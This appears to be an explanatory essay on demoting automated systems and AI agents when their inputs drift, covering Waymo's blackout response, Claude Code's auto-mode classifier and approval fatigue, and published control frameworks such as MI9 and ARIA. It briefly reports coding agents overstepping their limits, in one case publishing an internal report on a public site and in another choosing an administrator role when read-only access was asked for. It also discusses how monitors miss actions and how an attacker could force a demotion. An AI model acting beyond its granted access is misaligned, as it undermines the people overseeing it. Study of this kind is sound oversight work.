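Suspending service earlier has drawbacks too. Waymo says that its procedure had worked in smaller outages, so a rule that suspended service whenever signals failed would have produced false demotions. After a suspension, each car still has to reach a depot or a parking place, and may have to cross several dark junctions on the way, which favours suspending early, while staff can still answer the cars' requests. At 3 pm, when Waymo was already recalling some cars, the queue of requests had not formed, but by 5:55 pm the cars it wanted to remove were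 waiting for confirmation.

Waymo later agreed to pause service in San Francisco before a storm in November 2026, because forecasters expected heavy rain and very high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A forecast gives the company time to park its fleet in an orderly way, but it would have no such warning of an earthquake, the case that worries Koopman most. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he says regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

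### What regulators have done since

The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, said soon after the blackout that they were looking into it. The DMV has since adopted new rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*) and must be able to move cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). The rules also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

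These rules would have applied to the worst failures of the blackout, including the 53-minute wait on the hotline, which is more than 100 times the new limit. Companies can decide how to meet the deadlines, which is reasonable, but a company could meet them on every ordinary day and still miss them in the next blackout.

A bill in the state senate would limit how many cars one remote worker can monitor. On its own, such a limit may be less useful than it looks. The invented fleet had one worker for every ten cars, compared with Waymo's one for every 43, and half of its cars still came to a standstill. It would have needed about one worker for every six. Testing whether a company can answer a simulated surge of requests would reveal more than its staffing ratio does, because the test would also reward the company for reducing unnecessary requests.

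The CPUC has meanwhile let Waymo expand. San Diego's public transport agency objected, citing the blackout as a reason to fear that robotaxis would block its buses and trams. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the permitted grounds for protest, since the staff had only to decide whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the rules. The staff asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved the plan in August without ruling on what happened in December.

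By then Waymo's cars had been involved in another traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor responded by asking for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Marking a blackout region would do little to help with holiday crowds. The DMV later barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The ban was unrelated to the blackout, but it is an example of a narrower demotion, which removes authority on one kind of road and leaves the rest of the service running.

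### Stopping cars on purpose

People can deliberately disable a system that stops when it receives unusual inputs. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stayed still until somebody removed the cone. Security specialists would call this a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable without breaking into it.

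Each cone stopped only one car, so the protesters had to visit every car they wanted to immobilise. An attack that occupied the shared staff could also make cars that nobody had touched wait. In the invented fleet, 67 of the 80 workers are free on an ordinary day. If each coned car took a worker ten minutes, about seven new cones a minute would occupy all 67.

The online clothes shop is easier to attack because the attacker doesn't have to go out into the street. Its CUSUM alarm has a threshold of 11.5, so if the count starts at zero, 25 claims in a row with unfamiliar documents would trigger it. Someone with a script could send those in a few minutes and demote the agent. A fraudster might want this in the hope that three overwhelmed clerks would approve claims the agent would have refused.

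The shop could raise the threshold and accept slower detection. It could also limit how much any one customer's claims add to the total, though an attacker with many accounts could get around this. Or it could withdraw the agent's authority only over claims with unfamiliar documents. The attacker's claims would then go to the clerks, and the agent could keep paying claims for shirts and shoes.

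## Claude Code: returning from automatic checks to manual approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It uses a Claude language model to edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it waits for the user's approval before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews those actions instead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

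The user then has to approve the agent's actions, much as Waymo's remote workers do. But each user handles approvals only for their own agent, so a shortage of staff is less of a worry than people approving actions without reading them. The trigger also differs from that of demotion for input drift, because Claude Code counts blocked actions instead of comparing inputs with a baseline.

### What the classifier reviews

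Claude Code handles many actions without the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

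Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage review. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and is tuned to favour blocking. If it decides to block, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls (single requests to run a command or use other software) by the company's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, adding the second stage raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%.

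The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from arguing for its own actions, but it also leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if the agent deletes a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

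### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

A single block doesn't demote the agent, which usually responds by looking for a safer way to do the task. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total number of blocks accumulates over the whole session and resets only when it reaches twenty. Users can't change the limit on either count.

Random false alarms would hardly ever reach these limits, since at a rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take 5,000 tool calls on average. But false blocks can have a common cause. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier is missing context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the company. The rule is therefore loosely connected to drift, because an agent that starts working with unfamiliar servers may be blocked much more often. But if an agent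 wrote bad code in an unfamiliar language without proposing anything that looked dangerous, the count would stay at zero.

The two counts also make poor use of the evidence. One allowed action resets the first to zero, and the second ignores whether twenty blocks occur in ten minutes or ten hours. Suppose the classifier normally blocks 0.4% of calls at random and the rate rises to 5%. Twenty blocks would take about 400 calls. A CUSUM monitor built for this change, with the refund agent's threshold of 11.5, would raise an alarm after about 140. The simple counts are easier to explain to users, though.

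No published figure shows how often sessions reach a limit. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at one customer, the software company Gusto, found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, so at most about one session in ten could have had three.

According to Anthropic's documentation, approving the prompted action is enough to resume auto mode, so a user who allows one command also returns authority over all later ones to the automatic checks. Nobody has to show that the cause of the blocks is gone. The MiniMed 670G, by contrast, required a new fingerstick reading.

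The documentation doesn't specify whether the classifier keeps checking actions during the pause. If the first approval ends the pause, this matters mainly for the action the user is asked to approve. That action is apparently the one the classifier has just blocked, in which case the user's approval overrides the block.

Whether returning to manual approval is wise depends on why the blocks happened. In March, Anthropic described the rule as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. In that case, the classifier has been right every time, and the pause gives the decision to a user who may be worse at judging the danger. But if the classifier lacks context, the user is the better judge because they know whose server it is. The number of blocks is the same in both cases, so the user has to work out which one applies.

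### When nobody is there to answer

Programmers can also run Claude Code from a script, with no user to prompt. In March, such a run ended when it reached a limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues the task. An agent can be blocked twenty times overnight and presumably keep working under the same classifier, without anyone looking at what went wrong.

In an ordinary session, the user may be asleep when a prompt appears. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 pm to 5 am. A prompt at midnight could have held up the work until he came back. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would wait for an answer to a prompt and lets the agent continue. Claude Code already does something similar in auto mode when the agent tries to delete an important folder, such as the user's home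 directory. It shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody responds.

Refusal is a better default here than it was for Waymo, because a file that the agent doesn't delete stays where it is, while a car that doesn't move may block a fire engine. Refusal can still do harm if it stops the agent halfway through a change it needed to complete.

The classifier can also fail to return a verdict. According to Anthropic's error guide, Claude Code then denies the action instead of running it unreviewed. If the check runs on Anthropic's server and ten responses in a row contain no verdict, auto mode stops the agent's turn, and a scripted run ends with an error. This is the cautious way to handle a monitor that gives no answer. It is less disruptive here than at the clothes shop, because a programmer can switch to manual mode and continue.

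### A dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with the classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

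The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts show how many dangerous commands different arrangements would have stopped.

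| Who can stop a command | Commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |
| The classifier, unless the user overrules it | 137 (13.0%) |

Switching off the classifier and relying on the user would be a move from the second row to the first. The last row is closest to what apparently happens to the prompted action in Claude Code. That row probably overstates the danger, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt, and a user who has just seen several blocks is likely to look more carefully.

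Demotion should therefore add human review to the automatic check instead of replacing it, even if drift makes the classifier worse. When either the user or the classifier can stop a command, together they stop at least as many as the user alone would, unless having the classifier makes the user less careful. It might, since the radiologists became less careful when given wrong suggestions. But even if users stopped reading entirely, the user alone would do better only if the classifier's detection rate fell from 89% to below 13.6%.

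The drawback is that false blocks would stop legitimate work. Users need a way to clear them, though it can require more than a click. Claude Code's auto mode already lets users clear many blocks by describing the exact action in a message. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking for that specific operation does. Typing out the dangerous part makes it harder to approve without noticing it. Since late October, Claude Code has also prevented users from approving a call in its list of recent blocks unless they can read the whole call on the screen.

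Human review added very little in the study. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise.

Human review may add more protection when the work is the reviewer's own. The 52 real actions in the March test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let about nine of them through. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users know what they meant, whereas the paid testers had no intentions of their own for the code. The 52 cases are a small sample, chosen partly because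 people had caught the problem, so they don't show how often users notice such actions.

### Approval fatigue

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the dangerous command's position at random or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many requests, is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it could also be that people who click without reading get through the most prompts.

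A user who returns to manual approval after hours in auto mode hasn't recently clicked through 50 prompts, so they may be closer to the 17% than to the 5%. But they may not have followed what the agent was doing, and people who rarely do a task can get worse at it. Their attention would probably also decline if manual approval lasted long. Claude Code's one-click restoration is too lenient a test of the agent, but it keeps the number of prompts low.

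In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. As with the refund clerks, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are still reading the prompts. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Unlike the insulin pump wearers who gave up automatic mode to escape constant requests, programmers who tire of prompts give up oversight. A demotion that triggers too many prompts could therefore leave the agent with more authority than it had before.

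The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking. This agrees with the company's account, but it is a commentator's impression rather than an independent measurement.

### How far the results carry over

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the August announcement that made auto mode the default. The study compares auto mode with people who mostly don't review each action carefully before approving it. In the spring, the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had instead presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all checks, and Anthropic's engineers wrote at the time that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

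The testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, nothing they cared about could break, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. Programmers working on their own company's database would probably catch more. But even if they caught three times as many of these commands, that would be only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. The classifier would probably still catch more than they would, at least when the commands are as obviously dangerous as these.

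Results from real sessions are harder to interpret because users choose their own mode. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, where a mistake can do the most damage. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good reviewers.

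None of these tests measured the classifier under drift. In the closest one, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried the classifier after Anthropic had improved it, using a separate set of simulated harmful actions that the developers had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the actions that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This shows that the improvement carried over to new examples, but not that the classifier would cope with a new kind of work.

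The classifier could well fail at the same time as the agent, because it is also a Claude model (Sonnet 5 by default) and in some configurations the same one. If a company introduces a deployment tool that neither has encountered, the agent may misuse it and the classifier may fail to block it. The fallback rule wouldn't help, because a classifier that is too lenient blocks fewer actions and the count of blocks never reaches its limit. A drift monitor would need another signal, such as the share of calls to unfamiliar tools or the classifier's results on occasional planted commands.

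### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic uses these figures as evidence that people scrutinize plans more closely. If that is right, it may be a reason for a demoted agent to submit plans.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one plan covers many actions. If users reject each command independently with a probability of 3%, the chance that they reject at least one of $n$ commands is $1 - 0.97^n$. For 16 commands this is 39%, the same as for one plan. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they have found a danger, since the option in Claude Code is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Researchers could test whether people catch more in plans by repeating the August study with a dangerous step hidden in a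 plan.

Approving plans still has advantages over approving individual commands. A single command can look harmless when its purpose is unclear, and one decision per task is less tiring than dozens. Until the user approves the plan, Claude Code's plan mode generally lets the agent read files and explore but not edit the source code, and by default the classifier reviews the commands the agent runs. Falling back to plan mode would therefore add human review without removing the classifier.

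However, approving a plan doesn't control everything the agent does afterward. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer would have been right to approve a plan to upload the report internally. In another incident, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could have caught this only if the plan named the role. The classifier stopped both actions.

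After a demotion, the agent could submit a plan for the user to approve, naming the systems it will change and the permissions it will use. The classifier would check each action against the approved plan, and any action outside it would need new approval. The classifier would have to read text that the agent wrote, which its designers normally avoid. The risk seems acceptable if the classifier reads only the approved version and irreversible actions still get a separate prompt.

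Plans suit programming because the steps of a task depend on one another. Refund claims are mostly independent, so a plan for the clothes shop's agent would have to be a rule for a group of claims, such as paying every phone claim where the battery fails a standard test. A clerk could study that rule instead of clicking through 300 claims a day. But a mistake in the rule would affect all 300, so the shop should first test it on claims clerks have already decided.

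## Designs for demoting AI agents that use software tools

Claude Code's user sits at the computer where the agent works and can usually see what it was doing when the approval prompts return. The clothes shop's refund agent works across a payment system, an order database, a courier's records and an email service, and nobody watches it. If the shop demotes it halfway through a claim, it will have changed some of those systems but not others.

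Several groups have published schemes for demoting tool-using agents since 2025. These schemes specify levels of authority in some detail but mostly leave the operator to deal with half-finished work. None of the schemes discussed here includes results from a deployed agent.

### Withdrawing authority from outside the agent

The shop can revoke the agent's credentials, block its calls at a gateway, or turn each call into a proposal. All three work outside the agent, so they don't rely on it to obey an instruction.

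A credential is a digital key that the agent presents with each request. The shop can revoke it so that the payment system refuses every request made with it. The agent may then lose harmless permissions too, such as looking up past payments, unless the shop has issued separate keys for reading and paying. Revocation can also be slow to take effect, because many systems accept a temporary key until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. At 1,000 claims a day, a key that lasts an hour could let the agent decide about 42 more claims after the alarm. A five-minute key would limit that to three or four.

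A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that controls which calls go through. After an alarm, it can block calls that write, or change something, while still allowing calls that only read data. The demotion takes effect with the next call. However, someone must first classify the calls as reads or writes, and the boundary isn't obvious. For example, sending an email doesn't change any of the shop's records, but the email may promise a customer a refund.

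The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) say that a financial firm should narrow or reject ARIA, their governance design, if important actions bypass its points of enforcement. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) moves the check into the application, through contracts that define which actions an agent may request. The shop's payment software would then carry out the refund, and would reject any request outside the contract, whichever route the request took. The shop would need such a contract for every application that can give away money.

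An approval gate turns calls into proposals. The gateway stores the details of each write call and shows them to a clerk. It should tell the agent that the call has not run and is waiting for a clerk. If the agent gets an ordinary error instead, it may try again and create five proposals for one refund, or look for another way to pay. If it gets a success message, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way. The gateway should also merge repeated calls for the same claim. *MI9*, a control framework by researchers at Barclays and Columbia University (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), also calls for feedback that a restricted agent can interpret, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop.

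Drift monitoring should also run independently of the agent. Suppose the refund agent labels every attached document and the monitor counts those the agent labels unfamiliar. If the agent starts to mistake battery reports for receipts, the count stays low when it should rise. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, requires at least one relevant signal that the agent neither produces nor passes on. The shop's monitor could take the product category directly from the order database.

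### A refund interrupted after the payment

Suppose the alarm goes off while the agent is handling a €180 claim for a phone, and the switch removes the agent's access just after it has sent the money.

| Step | State at demotion | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Check the courier's record | Done | Nothing |
| Send €180 | Done | Leave the payment in place and have a clerk review it |
| Mark the order as refunded | Not done | Copy the payment into the order record with a script |
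| Cancel the replacement phone | Not done | Have a clerk cancel it before it ships |
| Email the customer | Not done | Send the email once the record is correct |

If the agent is demoted after it sends a refund but before it updates the order record, the record still shows an open claim, and a clerk who picks it up may pay a second time. Neither the agent nor the clerk would have made this mistake alone. The shop can prevent it by having the agent write "refund in progress" in the record before it sends any money. If the agent is then interrupted, the clerk can see from the note that the payment system needs checking.

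The shop could instead try to undo the payment with a compensating action, which counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. For example, it could ask the customer for the money back and send a corrected email. This may not work if the customer has spent the money, and it may be unjustified, since at the error rate assumed earlier, four out of five of the agent's decisions on unfamiliar claims are still correct. Finishing the paperwork and reviewing the payment therefore makes more sense than reversing it automatically. Either way, a clerk or a script with its own credentials has to do the work, because the agent no longer has access.

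Wang and colleagues give an example from finance, where mistakes are more expensive. Stopping a trading agent halfway can leave a position unhedged, meaning exposed to price changes that a second trade should have offset. One level of their framework lets the agent finish its current task but not begin new plans. That is reasonable when tasks are short and a half-finished state is dangerous, but it leaves authority with an agent that the monitor has just flagged. A narrower exception would be enough for the shop, where the gateway could let the agent complete the records for payments it has already sent while blocking any new payment.

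The number of interrupted tasks depends on how long each one lasts. If a claim takes three minutes, the agent has about two in progress at any moment. If a third of all claims wait two days for a photograph from the customer, more than 660 are open when the alarm goes off. Most of these can go to the clerks, since no money has moved.

Demotion also doesn't correct decisions the agent made before the alarm. In the earlier CUSUM example, the agent decided roughly 114 claims with unfamiliar documents between the start of the drift and the alarm. At five minutes each, the clerks could check them all in under ten hours. To estimate where to start checking, they can use the last time the CUSUM total was zero.

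### Permissions that sub-agents keep

An agent can also hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the refund agent uses a sub-agent that contacts the courier and can issue €20 of store credit for late parcels. If the switch revokes only the refund agent's key, the sub-agent can still issue credit.

Wang and colleagues record who delegated which permission to whom, so that a restriction on one agent can extend to the sub-agents it created. Delegated permissions also expire, which limits the damage if the switch to recommendation-only operation misses one. A permission that covers a single claim needs little cleanup.

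However, a cascade of revocations can interrupt unrelated work. If the shop's delivery desk uses the same sub-agent to trace parcels, disabling it would stop that work too. The shop should cancel only the permissions that came from the refund agent, which requires a record of each permission's source. It should also look for jobs that the agent has scheduled. A batch of payments due on Friday may run under the shop's own credentials and go out three days after the agent lost its access.

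### Proposals that go stale

The three clerks can't keep up with the agent's proposals, and by 20 hours after the alarm, a new claim has to wait just over two days. During that wait, the customer may get the money back through their bank, and a clerk who then accepts the old proposal would refund them a second time.

The shop could store the facts each proposal depends on, such as the order's status and the amount already refunded, and have the gateway check them again when the clerk clicks. If any had changed, the gateway would discard the proposal. This would help more than an expiry time, which works badly with a growing queue. If proposals expired after 48 hours, nearly every one made after the first day would lapse before a clerk reached it. The shop could also have the agent draft its proposal only when a clerk opens the claim, so that it has no time to go stale.

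Wang and colleagues illustrate time limits with a bank transfer that a manager must approve within 60 seconds. If the approval is late, the system may record a violation and pass it to the component that decides on restrictions. Such a limit could suit a staffed trading desk. In the shop, approvals would mostly be late because the clerks were busy or away, and the agent might lose more authority as a result.

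### Recovery steps that fail in combination

*Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, part of AWS's guidance on running agents, warns that teams build recovery logic for each component but never test it in combination, so they discover cascading failures only in real incidents.

The refund scheme could fail this way by paying an €18 claim twice, even if the switch, the scheduler and the fallback rule all work as designed. The agent sends the money, but the switch revokes its access before it can update the order. The scheduler, which restarts failed tasks, detects the missing update and starts the claim again. The fallback rule, which pays every claim under €20, then sends another €18.

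The shop could find such faults by running a copy of its systems with test money, demoting the agent after each step of a claim, and checking whether the payments and order records agree. AWS treats end-to-end drills outside production as a mark of a fairly mature organisation. It also wants operators to have rehearsed instructions they can follow without the agent's infrastructure, and mentions emergency procedures stored in the systems they are meant to work around. If the clerks look up instructions through a chatbot behind the same gateway, a demotion could lock them out of the instructions they need. AWS gives no figures on how often these problems occur and recommends its own products throughout, but a drill costs little compared with a day of double payments.

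### Why shadow logs of multi-step agents degrade

A hospital can test a prediction model silently because the model needs only data that the hospital already collects, but an agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. In shadow operation, the refund agent might propose asking a customer for a photograph of the phone's battery screen. Nobody sends the request, and the clerk, who knows that this phone model has faulty batteries, pays the refund immediately. The log contains only one useful proposal, because everything the agent plans after it depends on a photograph that it never received.

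The problem grows with the length of the task. If the agent and the clerk choose the same action with probability $q$ at each step that changes something, the chance that the log still matches real events after $k$ such steps is $q^k$. With $q = 0.9$, that is 53% after six steps and 12% after twenty. The tasks where the log keeps matching are also likely to be the easy ones, so scoring only those would overstate the agent's performance.

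Researchers have given little attention to how long evidence about an agent stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 were mainly about validity over time, compared with 105 about behaviour. These counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality, and a single reviewer screened the papers.

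The operator can give the agent simulated results. In the strictest level of Wang and colleagues' framework, the agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no effect outside. This works well for predictable results, such as a confirmation that a payment went through. It works less well for simulating how customers respond, and worst for the new kind of customer whose claims caused the alarm, because a simulator built from old cases contains no examples of them. Wang and colleagues evaluated how well the framework detects and blocks violations, but not whether an agent's behaviour in isolation predicts its behaviour outside.

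Restarting the agent from the state the human produced avoids invented data. After the clerk pays the phone claim, the agent receives the updated record and plans the rest of the task from there. The drawback is that the clerk keeps repairing the agent's mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of steps right when it starts each one from a competent clerk's work looks reliable, but if it worked alone and never recovered from an error, it would complete only 74% of six-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. It might do better if it noticed its own errors, but no one can tell from the log whether it does.

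The third remedy is to score only the agent's proposed next step, by comparing it with what the clerk did from the same state. This requires no guesses about what would have happened. But it can't detect a plan whose steps each look sensible but together fail to achieve the goal, and it penalizes the agent for taking a different route to an equally good result.

An approval gate may provide better evidence about whole tasks than shadow operation, because when a clerk accepts a proposal, the action really happens and the agent's next step follows from a real result. But the clerk may accept a bad proposal without much thought. The shop could start with next-step scoring, which risks no money, and then put a few claims through the gate from beginning to end, with a second clerk deciding the same claims without seeing the proposals.

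### How the published designs compare

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a software library that tightens an agent's limits as its behaviour drifts. The table compares it with the other designs.

| Design | Trigger | Levels | Fallback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI9, Wang and colleagues | Broken rules, changed permissions or drift in behaviour | Closer monitoring, no new plans, fewer tools, isolation | Human review and read-only tools | 1,033 synthetic scenarios |
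| RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary | Drift, bias or instability, measured or predicted | Ever tighter thresholds, then a full stop | A person, after the stop | Software and worked examples, no measured results |
| ARIA, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | Violations, drift across a group of agents, or repeated approaches to a limit | Five, from review of every output to audit afterwards | Human approval or review | Two simulations |
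| Epi-Logic, Wetzk | Signs that the agent's assumptions no longer hold | Gradually less autonomy | A person or another validated set of assumptions | None yet |

Of these designs, ARIA is the closest to demotion as described here. Its two lowest levels are recommendation-only. At L0, a person reviews every output before it takes effect, and at L1, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it within a set time. At L2 the agent acts alone within tight limits, at L3 within broad ones, and at L4 people only audit its work and review exceptions. The researchers call this scale a simplification. In practice, they want authority to depend on factors such as the size of a decision and whether it is reversible, so the refund agent might be at L3 for a shirt and at L1 for a phone.

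MI9, RiskGate and ARIA mainly monitor what agents do, not what they receive. ARIA's drift measure compares the observed distribution of a group's decisions with the expected one:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{observed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{expected}})}{\ln 2}.$$

Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions that don't overlap. If the refund agent paid 70% of phone claims, as it had with clothing claims, $M_2$ would stay at 1 and not detect the phone claims, even if the money went to the wrong customers. If the share of paid claims rose from 70% to 90%, $M_2$ would fall only to about 0.95, so the shop would have to set the threshold from data instead of choosing a number that sounds strict. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss harms that leave the monitored distribution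 unchanged.

Wetzk's proposal could detect the phone claims sooner. An operator writes down the conditions under which the agent's method applies, and software checks them while the agent runs. One condition for the refund agent could be that the product is clothing. The first phone claim would violate it, whereas the CUSUM monitor needed about 85 claims to detect the change. The checks catch only changes that violate a condition someone thought to write down. Wetzk also assumes, as a hypothesis to test, that checking such conditions is more reliable than doing the task, as in Sha's sorting example.

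### Restoration by an operator

ARIA lets software reduce an agent's authority immediately but never raise it automatically. An upgrade needs documented human approval, evidence from stress tests, a way to reverse the change, and a deadline for recertifying the agent. Important upgrades also need independent validation. ARIA also requires a test of reviewers' competence before automation and regular practice afterwards. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to take these reviewer requirements seriously.

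RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten thresholds or stop the agent, but only an operator can loosen restrictions. The controller tightens thresholds when an overall health index falls below 0.3, when a constraint fails, or when a straight line through the last 50 index values predicts trouble soon. For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second would reach zero in about 35 seconds.

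This one-way rule prevents an attacker from getting the system to loosen its limits, but it can also lead the controller to keep tightening them until the agent stops. RiskGate scores each drift measurement as $(\tau - D)/\tau$, where $D$ is the measured drift and $\tau$ the threshold. With $D = 0.06$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the score is 0.40. If the controller tightens $\tau$ to 0.08, the score drops to 0.25 although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The lower score reduces the index, which can trigger another tightening. Marín and Chaudhary expect tighter thresholds to block more actions and so bring the agent's behaviour back towards normal, but they leave that to later tests. They also prove that the controller always has a permitted action, which is easy to show because stopping is always permitted. They call the theorem deliberately weak.

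### What has been tested

MI9 has the most test results. It detected 99.8% of the violations in its synthetic scenarios, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. But it blocked only 58% of attempted violations while they were happening, which matters more for a demotion scheme. Gemini language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results. The comparison also favoured MI9 because the competing tools received no events about the agents' reasoning, such as changes of goal, where Wang and colleagues believe most violations begin.

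ARIA's first simulation includes demotion. Two hundred simple credit-scoring programs assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had thinner credit files. Every program passed its own fairness check, yet the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41. When the researchers reduced the authority of the worst tenth of the programs and added corrective feedback, the gap stayed at 0.052. They don't separate the effects of these two measures, and the control mechanism used immediate, exact measurements of the gap, which a bank would not have.

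In the second simulation, $M_2$ gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. This is largely because the researchers designed the simulation so that harmless actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited ones increased. They describe both simulations as illustrations and say the work is not evidence of what Santander, the bank where they work, has deployed.

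*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) also reports results from a simulation, in this case of 847 workflows. Task success was 42% lower in drifting systems than in stable ones (50.6% against 87.3%), and human interventions were more frequent (0.98 per task against 0.31). The drift was in the agents' behaviour, not in their inputs. Rath classified systems as drifting by a stability score that includes human interventions and error patterns, so part of the difference follows from the definition. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the simulation among the observed data behind their claim that, once drift has begun, an agent without adaptive controls will cross a limit within hundreds of operations. Real agents could easily drift much more slowly, or faster.

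### What the law requires

NIST's call for ways to disengage AI systems is voluntary and sets no trigger or deadline.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require automatic demotion either. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people override or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. A stop button that only cuts off access may not achieve this, because it could leave a payment without a matching record. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

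A drift alarm alone may not meet that standard. The Act also doesn't mention shadow operation, so a bank that wants to keep logging a suspended credit agent's outputs should ask the regulator whether that still counts as use.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Refunds for clothes and phones are not on the list, so the shop would probably have none of these duties and would have to decide for itself how much of this machinery its agent needs.
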